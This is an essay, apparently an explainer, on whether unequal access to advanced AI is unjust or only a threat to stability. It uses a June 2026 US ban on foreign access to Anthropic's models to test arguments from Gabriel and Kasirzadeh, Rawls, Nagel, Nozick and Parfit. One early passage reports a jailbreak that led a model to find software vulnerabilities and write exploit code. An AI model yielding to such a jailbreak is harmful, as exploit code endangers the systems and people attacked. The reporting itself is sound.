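# Is unequal access to advanced AI unjust, or only a threat to stability?

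## What is the question, and how unequal is access to advanced AI?

*Advanced AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these systems, and the companies and their governments decide who else may use them. Some people object that this arrangement wrongs those left out. Others see no wrong in it but think it endangers either the world at large or the leading states and firms. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two American AI models, a clear case for comparing these views.

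### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic, a US AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer networks.

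Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from both models. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included its own foreign staff. The company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

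The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern. Officials gave Anthropic only spoken evidence that someone could get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The legal site Just Security noted at the time that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Anthropic traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models already on the market found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak was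 no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for the order (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). For one of its two legal grounds, the Commerce Department took a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and applied it to every foreign person. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

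The order applied even to US allies, including Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, as The News International reported in *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Foreign institutions had until then been part of the defensive effort. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier preview of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

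The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its international partners. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

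### Three objections

Someone who thought the order was a mistake could have meant that it wronged the people it shut out. This is a claim of justice. It means that a person or a people is owed something, and that withholding it wrongs them whatever the holder gains or loses. A *holder* is a state or firm that controls advanced AI and can grant or refuse access to it. In June there were two, and the state overruled the firm. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came close to this view before the cut-off, when he called for an equitable order in which "no one country can use technology to dominate the others" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Someone who makes the justice objection can accept that the cut-off made the world a little safer and still ask what the United States owes to the Canadians and Japanese who lost access.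 The philosophical grounds for such a claim are a separate and disputed matter.

A critic could also have meant that the order endangered everyone. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Losing the models could have left hospitals and power grids in several countries easier to attack, or led other governments to build their own systems in a hurry and with less care. Anyone who cares about the people affected has a moral reason to avoid such results, but that reason concerns consequences and need not identify anyone whom the order wronged. Concern for everyone's safety can also be a reason to restrict access. The Commerce Department justified the order by citing a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence,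 and wide access may help attackers more than defenders. The common-danger objection therefore depends on the effects of access in a way that the justice objection does not.

Much of the criticism inside the United States was instead that the country had harmed itself. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage for a while but would encourage allies to gradually stop relying on American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argued that the order undercut the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. These are prudential reasons, which rest on the agent's own interests, so someone who thinks the United States owes foreigners nothing could accept them all. Iwry did mention America's moral leadership, but as a source of the country's influence,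 so his argument is still prudential.

The word "stability" appears in both the common-danger objection and the prudential one, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose unequal access to AI sets off an arms race between two states that have none, and the race ends in a war that does no harm to the holder, which is far away and well defended. There was a strong moral reason to prevent this loss of stability, but the holder had no prudential reason to do so. If instead a holder's allies calmly switch to another supplier, the holder loses influence, while the world may be as peaceful as before. Calling unequal access "only" a threat to stability therefore doesn't make clear whether the speaker is making a moral point or giving the holder advice.

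Politicians in the excluded countries mostly did not raise these objections. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of what can happen "with overreliance on certain models" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Both men drew a lesson for their own countries about depending on foreign suppliers, and that lesson holds whether or not the supplier did anything wrong.

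### Four kinds of inequality

Complaints about unequal AI also concern different kinds of inequality. A country or person can lack control over AI development, meaning a part in deciding which systems companies build and with what safeguards. They can lack access, meaning the ability to use the systems. They can lack a share of the proceeds, meaning the money and other gains from AI. And they can lack a say over the rules that govern AI.

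These are sometimes separate in practice, as they were in June. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but British users still lost access to the model. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use their own company's models. The most authoritative survey of access to AI more widely is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of scientists that the General Assembly established in 2025. The panel published it on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 returned, and warned that countries which rely on foreign models and cloud services may "gain access to AI while losing practical control" over standards and safeguards.

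**Control over development.** The panel estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China thus produced about a third of the models with about a seventh of the computing power, which suggests that output depends on more than computing power, although the count gives modest and leading models equal weight. Private firms made 91% of the notable models, so companies largely make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, even in the two leading countries.

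The computing shares match the research group Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, so they are well over a year old. Later evidence gives no sign that the concentration has eased. Epoch's count of chips by owner shows that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China's position may worsen too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 report in which the group estimated that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia.

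Countries' shares also shift quickly because total capacity grows so fast. World AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country whose capacity stays the same has less than a third of its former share after one year.

**Access.** AI use is distributed differently from computing power. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1%. The United States, which has most of the world's computing power, ranked 21st, with 31.3%. People in a country can evidently use AI widely even if the country controls little of it.

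The gap in AI use between richer and poorer regions is growing, at least by one measure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* put the shares at 27.5% and 15.4% in the following quarter. The difference widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but working-age people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as those in the South. Microsoft derives these estimates from activity on its own products, and Our World in Data, in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), cautions that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also include anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who tried a free chatbot once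 counts the same as an engineer who uses the most capable models all day. The figures measure AI use in general, and the gap in access to advanced AI could be much wider.

Chip ownership is an indirect guide to who earns money from AI. The panel warned that firms in such concentrated markets can charge high prices, and that governments relying on wage taxes may run short of revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI. Access also doesn't bring benefits by itself. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of thousands because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

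Countries have unequal say over the rules for AI. The panel cited a United Nations finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, so wealth doesn't guarantee influence.

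### What turns on the choice of objection

On 17 June the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks with other Group of Seven leaders and the heads of AI companies on a way round the ban. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that the idea was to supply the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Whether such a scheme would be enough depends on whether one objects to unequal access as unjust or as a threat to stability.

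A list limited to rich democracies fits the prudential objection well. A self-interested holder of advanced AI has reason to include countries it needs or fears, and France and Japan are valuable allies and large markets. It has little reason to include a small, poor country that can neither help nor hurt it. The common-danger objection might support including a rival, if the rival's fear of falling behind could start a war, and excluding a friendly state whose computers are easy to steal from. On the justice objection, a country's usefulness or threat to the holder is irrelevant, so the list is hard to defend unless only rich democracies have a claim to access.

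The amount of access each concern supports also differs. On grounds of prudence, the right amount is the least that keeps the others cooperative. To avoid a common danger, it is whatever level makes disaster least likely, which for some capabilities may be zero for nearly everyone. The amount justice requires depends on the theory, and is perhaps enough for a decent life or perhaps an equal share.

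When the duty to widen access ends also depends on the reason for it. A prudential reason lapses once the holder of advanced AI no longer needs or fears those excluded, even if they are then worse off than ever. A reason based on common danger lasts as long as wider access lowers the risk, and becomes a reason to restrict access if wider access would raise it. A claim of justice lasts as long as its grounds do, however strong the holder becomes.

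We must also specify which inequality needs a remedy. The return of Fable 5 within three weeks remedied the loss of access in June. It did not resolve Philippe's worry that access could be cut off, because the United States kept the power to withdraw the model. If an *excluded party* is one that has no access, or only access that a holder can withdraw, then France was an excluded party both before the order of 12 June and after the model came back on 1 July.

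## Do those left out have a claim of justice to share in advanced AI?

France may want secure access to advanced AI without having any right to it. Showing that an excluded party has a claim of justice requires explaining why a holder owes it anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer five explanations in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, where they argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in making it. They define advanced technology as inventions that could transform many areas of life and do enormous good. They expect AI to qualify, but accept that the claim may not apply to it if it turns out to be less important.

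This claim requires that people be able to enjoy the goods or services in practice, not just have an opportunity to benefit. The benefit may reach them indirectly, through a clinic or a government, or as money, so someone could receive everything the claim requires without using an AI model. The claim is mainly about the proceeds of AI, and it concerns access only where access is a good way to deliver the benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a say over the rules as a separate matter, though they think people probably have a claim to that too.

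Both authors work at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and state that the views are their own. Their conclusion could cost Google a great deal if it meant giving away profits. But they accept that ordinary sales can satisfy the claim, as long as high prices don't shut too many people out. A company could therefore satisfy it by selling cheaply to the whole world while keeping full control of its models.

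### Human rights

Every person has a right to the basics of a decent life, such as food, shelter, health care and education. Sometimes only a particular technology can provide them, as when a new drug is the only way to stop an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that in such cases people have a claim on the technology itself, and that this claim overrides the owner's wish for exclusive control.

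International law also contains a right to science. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this right because they thought their countries could not develop without science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) contains a similar right. But Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, so an AI company could appeal to it too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower idea of human rights, centred on basic needs.

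The duty to meet those needs falls first on a person's own state. If that state fails, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which could be a richer country or an AI company. Some philosophers think instead that everyone has the duty from the start and has some freedom to choose how to fulfil it.

An obvious objection is that few people need AI to secure their basic rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede this for most present uses, with exceptions such as forecasting extreme weather. They reply that the standard of a decent life rises with technology, so if AI made much better health care possible, people could claim more. They add that people can have a claim to a technology if it is the best available way to meet a need, even if it is not the only way. Mobile phones, for example, helped people in poor countries earn a living and get health information while slower reforms stalled.

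That reply succeeds for only some uses of AI. The eye-screening programme in India depended on existing clinics. Where there are no clinics, the right to health care supports a claim to clinics before it supports a claim to AI. The human rights argument also gives nobody a further claim once everyone's basic rights are secure, so it offers very little support for a claim by France.

### Beneficence

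The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good to others, has no such limit. If people can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Those who hold advanced AI could do so by spreading its benefits, and the duty covers anyone who would gain, rich or poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh choose this modest principle over act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always bring about the best overall result, because many philosophers find that theory too demanding.

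Advanced AI is very expensive to build, so a holder may object that sharing it costs more than a little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost against the possible gain to the world, which they consider vast. Some philosophers disagree, because a large sacrifice is still large to the person who makes it, however much others gain. The principle is most convincing once a model exists, since letting one more person use it costs far less than building it did. But developers who expected to give away most of the gains might not build the next model, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers need a fair return.

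One can also accept this argument and still deny that the excluded have a claim of justice, because a duty to do good need not be owed to anyone in particular. If a holder of advanced AI could help a billion people and helps only half of them, it has done less good than it could, but it isn't clear that it has wronged each of the others.

### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to the common intuition that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, which is the basis of the theory called luck egalitarianism. Access to steam power and electricity did much to determine which countries became rich, and access to AI may do the same. Those who have been lucky should therefore use AI to make life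 chances fairer. On some accounts this duty belongs mainly to states, and on others it also binds companies and individuals. It continues after everyone's basic needs are met, as long as luck gives some people better prospects than others.

One objection is that those lucky enough to have advanced AI should share money instead, since a poor country might prefer vaccines, roads or cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time, and that rich countries are not making the cash transfers that fairness would require. When governments fail to act, they argue, more of the responsibility falls on those who control another effective tool. This argument is a good reason for an AI company not to wait for governments, but it doesn't give poor countries a special claim to AI if money would help them more.

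A sceptic can also agree that the world is unfair but deny that anyone must correct it. Libertarians, for example, often hold that people have enforceable duties only to those they have wronged. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the intuition about luck may not answer this objection, and turn to arguments about how those who have advanced AI are connected to those who don't. The luck argument also assumes that the gap between people is bad in itself, which many egalitarians dispute.

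### The shared stock of knowledge

The holders of advanced AI did not build it entirely by themselves, though need and luck would matter even if they had. They used mathematics that goes back to Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded science, universities and power grids, and text that vast numbers of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that those who take from the common stock of knowledge should add to it, a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism. They also conclude that everyone who contributes to the work today, such as miners of rare minerals and teachers who train engineers, should get a fair return. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments reward all contributors fairly.

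Those who profit from the stock owe the debt, and they could repay part of it by publishing their research. Where publishing would be dangerous, they could provide useful services instead.

It is hard to believe that everyone has contributed, and the paper itself mentions small children and the inhabitants of remote islands as possible exceptions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical policy is to benefit everyone. That may be sensible, but it gives those who hold advanced AI a practical reason to include the islanders without showing that the islanders have earned a share.

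Contributions are also very unequal. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* that more than half of online content is in English, although the world has over 7,000 languages. If people's claims depended on how much they had added to the training data, writers in Britain and Canada would have larger claims than speakers of Javanese. The argument from contribution can support claims to more than basic needs, and it supports France's claim much more strongly than the human rights argument does, but it may favour people who are already well off.

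### The rules of the world economy

The last of the five arguments concerns the world economy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that a system needs principles of justice if it involves large-scale cooperation, enforces its rules by coercion and shapes people's lives whether or not they agree to it. The world economy does all three, and it falls short of even modest standards, since hunger affects 650 million people and stunted growth 150 million children. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh blame this partly on trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries, and on the practice of letting whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. Those who benefit from unjust rules share a responsibility to put things right, as do those with the power to help, and AI companies belong to both groups.

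If trade rules are unjust, though, the natural remedy is to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), which its editors revised in June 2026, similarly argues that if the World Trade Organization forces harmful policies on weak states, it should stop, and that this conclusion doesn't depend on a principle of equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that governments could reform trade directly, but they again argue for involving AI companies because governments have not done enough.

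How long those left out have a claim to share in advanced AI depends on what justice requires. If a just world economy need only keep everyone above a decent minimum, the claim ends once everyone reaches that minimum, but it continues if justice also requires limiting inequality above that level.

### How much would holders owe?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those who hold advanced AI owe something significant to everyone, and that nobody has a moral right to keep all the benefits. They don't conclude that everyone should get an equal share, because people who put in more work or money may deserve more. The right amount also depends on how badly off people are, how large the gains are and what others are doing to help. They describe the claim as *pro tanto*, which means it has real weight but other considerations can outweigh it. They leave open how to share the benefits, and the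 options range from giving people free access to setting up a trust that would pay out part of the profits. They also list arguments they don't develop, including one based on compensation for the risks that AI developers impose on everyone.

They argue that the five arguments are stronger together than apart. This is true of the general conclusion, but the arguments do not all support the same claim. Human rights support a firm claim, but only to a decent minimum. Past contributions create a debt, but only to contributors. Beneficence supports sharing with everyone, without limit, though perhaps not as something owed. A claim of justice that covers everyone and continues above basic needs depends mostly on the argument from luck or on the view that the world economy is subject to egalitarian principles. Those are also the most disputed parts of the case.

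On this account, the brief loss of access to Fable 5 was probably not unjust in itself, because people abroad could still benefit from AI in other ways. A lasting policy of keeping AI's benefits at home would be unjust.

### Burdens on poorer countries, and goods meant for all

Sahebi and Formosa start from the harm that AI does to people in poorer countries. They use the capabilities approach, in which justice depends on what people are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and held that a life of dignity requires a threshold level of each. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes these thresholds harder to reach. Mining raw materials for the AI industry damages farms and water supplies and injures workers, including children. Other workers label disturbing material for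 low pay and with little psychological support. People in the same countries may also miss out on the benefits, because AI models work less well in their languages and developers design medical AI for patients in rich countries.

The evidence about mines and working conditions is especially useful because even someone who thinks that holders owe strangers nothing, including a duty to share, can agree that holders should not profit from injuring them. But giving miners access to an AI model is no substitute for making a dangerous mine safer. Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that mining for televisions and fridges raises the same problem. Their evidence on language comes largely from tests published in 2023, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Sahebi and Formosa also admit that it is difficult to say where the thresholds lie.

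Their claim ends once they reach the thresholds, but these are higher than bare survival. Control over one's environment includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. Sahebi and Formosa point out that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China in effect write the rules on AI for everyone else. Poorer countries also lack the capital to compete with the leading companies and so come to rely on them. The capabilities approach can therefore support a claim to a say, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave aside.

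A religious argument for sharing does not depend on evidence of harm or contribution. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a papal letter on AI and the human person, includes the universal destination of goods among the principles of Catholic social teaching. According to this principle, God meant the goods of the earth for everybody, so private property is legitimate but owners must not use it to shut others out of what they need. The pope signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

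This principle would give the remote islander a claim, which the argument from contributions cannot do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the letter for that purpose, alongside Thomas Paine's view that the earth in its uncultivated state belongs to everyone. Common ownership most clearly covers the minerals in chips, since nobody made them. A holder of advanced AI could accept this, pay the world rent for the minerals and keep the rest of its profits. The principle supports a claim to the AI models themselves only if it also covers things people have made. Many non-believers will want a different reason to accept the principle, and the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne have defended a global trust for natural resources on other grounds.

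### Does justice stop at the border?

Philosophers have disagreed about whether justice between countries requires equal or near-equal shares since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Rawls argued that inequalities in goods such as income and wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off group, a rule he called the difference principle. He applied it only within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he set out eight principles for relations between peoples, none of which limits inequality in this way. Pogge had already objected to this omission in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, which responded to an earlier version of Rawls's theory.

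Rawls did include a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the institutions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that once a society can govern itself decently, other societies owe it no further transfers, however rich they become. Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and its own decisions, and that it would therefore be wrong to make one people pay for another's choices about saving or education.

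On this view, a burdened society could claim help with using AI if that would improve its courts or schools, but France could claim no share. But Rawls accepted that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on the relations between them. If the gap in AI became so wide that France could no longer negotiate treaties as an equal, Rawls would have had reason to object. His view of what makes countries rich would also be less plausible if prosperity came to depend on decisions in Washington or Beijing about who may use AI.

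Thomas Nagel went further in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He argued that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws and also acts in their name. Because it asks them to accept the laws as their own, they are entitled to ask why those laws leave some of them with less. Nagel thought foreigners are not entitled to ask this. People everywhere have humanitarian duties, such as preventing starvation, but he did not regard these as duties of justice.

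Charles Beitz took the opposite view, arguing that countries now depend on each other so much that the world forms one scheme of cooperation, and that the difference principle should apply worldwide. Thomas Pogge added that nationality is as much an accident of birth as race or class. Brian Barry answered that trade alone doesn't create a shared enterprise, since prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without owing their trading partners a fair share of everything.

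Simon Caney's version does not depend on trade or institutions. He imagines two societies, one rich and one poor, that know of each other but have no contact. He then compares a person from each who have the same abilities and needs. The person in the rich society has more and has done nothing to earn it. Critics reply with the example of Atlantis, an island that rises from the sea into a perfectly just world. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person elsewhere. Critics object that Caney's view requires the Atlanteans to share, although their arrival has harmed nobody. The example has less force against sharing AI, because those who hold AI did not build it in isolation.

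Pogge later argued that rich countries impose rules that keep others poor, and that this violates the right of the poor not to be harmed rather than merely failing to help them. His critics ask what the poor would have had under other rules, since harm has to be measured against some baseline. The same difficulty arises with AI, because an excluded country may be worse off than it would be with a fair share but no worse off than if nobody had built AI.

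The dispute matters much less for the poorest people than for everyone else. Rawls and Nagel both accept duties to people in extreme need, though Nagel would not call them duties of justice. If AI were the best way to prevent deaths from disease, their views would support much the same help as the human rights argument. A French claim to a share of the proceeds depends heavily on whether egalitarian justice applies across borders.

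### Does dependence on AI suppliers change the answer?

A few suppliers may come to hold great power over people abroad, but Nagel ties claims of justice to a different relation, in which a state asks people to accept its laws as their own. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of class notes, quotes his discussion of would-be immigrants and foreign traders stopped at a border. In his view, the state does not ask this of them, so it owes them no justification beyond respect for their basic human rights. A Canadian who lost access to Fable 5 in June was in the same position. Anthropic's foreign staff inside the United States had a better case because they lived under American law, though it is less clear whether a state acts in the name of residents who cannot vote.

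The companies do not fit Nagel's account either. A supplier may be able to switch off software that a foreign hospital needs, but it deals with the hospital by contract and does not claim to govern its patients.

The Pomona class asked whether Nagel's condition makes the case for equality weaker in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because a dictator's subjects have less responsibility for the laws. By the same reasoning, a holder of advanced AI that made other countries dependent and never sought their agreement would seem to owe them less than one that gave them a vote, which is an odd result. In *Indifference to the World*, a review of Nagel's article, Gordon (2005) similarly objects that, on Nagel's account, people have a reason to limit inequality only if they want to form certain social bonds. A holder could then avoid the duty to limit inequality by not forming those bonds.

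Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel rejected Nagel's all-or-nothing condition in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006). They argued that although countries are formally free to leave the WTO, "opting out is not a real option" because they would lose access to world markets. They thought bodies like the WTO owe people "inclusion", which is less than equality. Darrell Moellendorf's similar test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that duties of justice arise in an association that is strong, largely involuntary and under human control, and that sets many of the background rules of people's lives.

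In June the supply of advanced AI was under human control, but other countries could still do without it, since weaker models that could do some of the same work remained on the market. If schools, hospitals and ministries came to depend on models from two or three suppliers, and had no good alternative, the supply would come much closer to meeting Moellendorf's test. The users would then have a reasonable claim that holders give them notice, reasons and some protection against sudden withdrawal, but they would still have no claim to an equal share of the profits.

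They might also have a claim against their own government. Gabriel argued in an earlier essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that AI increasingly shapes a society's main institutions, so egalitarian principles apply to its use in those institutions. If France used an American model to decide who receives welfare payments, French claimants could demand a justification from the French government even if the US government owed them none.

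### The maker's right to keep what it makes

Robert Nozick gave the best-known case against a duty to share in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone, or received in a voluntary exchange or as a gift, however unequal the result. He discussed a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials that anyone can obtain and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick thought the researcher wrongs no one, because others are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. An AI company could make the same argument about its models.

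Publicly funded science seems to weaken that defence, because the company did not make everything that went into the product. Nozick had an answer to this too. Suppose your neighbours broadcast entertainment to the whole street over loudspeakers. You enjoy it, but you never asked for it, so they can't force you to take a turn at running the system. Published science likewise benefits people who did not ask for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do more than overhear a broadcast, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

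This difference is real, but it does not settle the matter. A novelist who spends years in a public library also makes active use of other people's work, but few would say she owes the whole world part of her royalties. Governments usually publish the science they fund so that anyone can use it, though they could have attached conditions. If taxpayers have a claim to a return, it belongs first to those who paid, most of whom live in rich countries. Public funding is therefore a better argument for taxing AI companies at home than for sharing the proceeds worldwide.

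Training data is a harder problem for the companies, because Nozick's theory requires that they acquired their materials justly. They meet this requirement where the text was free for anyone to use or they paid for it, but where they copied books or pictures without the permission of people who had a right to refuse, they owe those people compensation. Training data can therefore defeat a company's claim to have earned all its profits justly, but the resulting debts are owed to particular writers and artists, and someone who has never put anything online gains no claim.

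Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also question the theory's foundations. A property right imposes a duty on everyone else to keep away, and they ask how one company can create such a duty for billions of people simply by making something. The question is most pressing when some of those people have urgent needs. A follower of Nozick can answer that people were free to do without the product before it existed and still are. That answer is convincing when the product is a luxury, but much less so when it is the only effective treatment for a fatal disease.

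Even if the entitlement argument is sound, it protects the makers of AI, not governments that restrict their sales. In June Anthropic was willing to supply customers abroad, but the United States government stopped it. Under Nozick's principles, the government's order would be an unjust interference with voluntary exchange unless the security risk was serious enough to justify it. This would be true even if no foreigner had any claim to a share in AI.

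## Is the gap itself unjust, or only what it leads to?

The argument from luck depends on the premise that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A made-up example helps to test that premise. Country A develops advanced AI, which raises its people's welfare from 100 to 1,000. Country B gets a little of the benefit, which raises its people's welfare from 50 to 80. The countries have equal populations and, for now, everyone within each country is equally well off. Nobody has lost anything, but the gap between the countries has grown from 50 to 920, and A's people have gone from being twice as well off as B's to more than twelve times as well off.

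The numbers measure how well people's lives go, not money, and each unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, doubts that anyone can measure people's opportunities on one scale across cultures. If one village has a school but no church and another has a church but no school, people who value schools and churches differently will disagree about which village is better off. He allows that comparisons may be possible in extreme cases, such as between a European country and Niger, and a gap of 920 is extreme.

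### Inequality as something bad in itself

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Parfit distinguished two ways to believe in equality. On the telic view, it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On the deontic view, inequality is unjust, but only if someone did wrong in producing or maintaining it.

A telic egalitarian would regret the gap between A and B even if the two countries had never heard of each other. In Parfit's example, nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and half of humanity has a welfare level of 100 while the other half has 200. Some people think it would be better if everyone were at 140, although the average would fall from 150. They can't be objecting to envy or exploitation, because neither half knows that the other exists.

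Telic egalitarians need not conclude that A should have done without AI, because nearly all of them value welfare too. In the example, the sum of the two countries' welfare per head has risen from 150 to 1,080. Parfit called egalitarians "strong" if they think more inequality can make things worse overall even when nobody loses. "Moderate" egalitarians think that in such cases the benefits always outweigh the inequality. A moderate would welcome A's breakthrough and still think the gap bad in itself. That belief can affect a moderate's overall verdict when the worse off lose. If AI had taken A to 1,000 and pushed B down from 50 to 40, a moderate could call the result worse despite A's much larger gain.

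Now suppose a disaster destroys A's AI and much else, so that A's people fall from 1,000 to 80 while B's people stay at 80. Since the gap has disappeared, a telic egalitarian has to say the disaster made things better in one way. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit named it the levelling-down objection. Anthropic levelled down on a small scale in June 2026 when it switched off its new models for Americans as well as foreigners.

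Moderates may reply that they would never call the disaster an improvement overall. Parfit (2012) answered that the objection is to the claim that it was good in any respect. Larry Temkin accepts that claim, and argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. In a passage Parfit quotes, Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he wouldn't blind anybody.

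Parfit thought the objection had "great force" but was not decisive. Many people believe it is bad if a mass murderer escapes punishment, even if punishing him would benefit nobody. If they are right, something can be bad without being bad for anyone, and inequality might be another example. Even so, the telic view adds little practical guidance here. A moderate would never ask A to give up its AI merely to close the gap, and A has less controversial reasons to share it.

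The deontic view avoids the levelling-down objection, because a deontic egalitarian can hold that there is a reason to reduce inequality only when doing so helps the worse off. On this view, how the gap arose matters more than its size. If nobody could have prevented the gap, it is not unjust. The gap in access to advanced AI is preventable, because A's government and companies decide who may use it. But many deontic theories require equal shares only among people who made something together or who belong to one community, and B's people may meet neither condition.

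B has a better complaint under Parfit's reading of Rawls, on which inequality is unjust only if it leaves the worst-off group worse off than that group could have been. B would therefore compare its position with what it could have had, not with the 50 it started from. If A could have shared its AI in a way that took B to 300, B's gain of 30 does not show that the gap is harmless. B could use this complaint only if egalitarian justice applies across borders, which Rawls denied.

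### Priority and sufficiency

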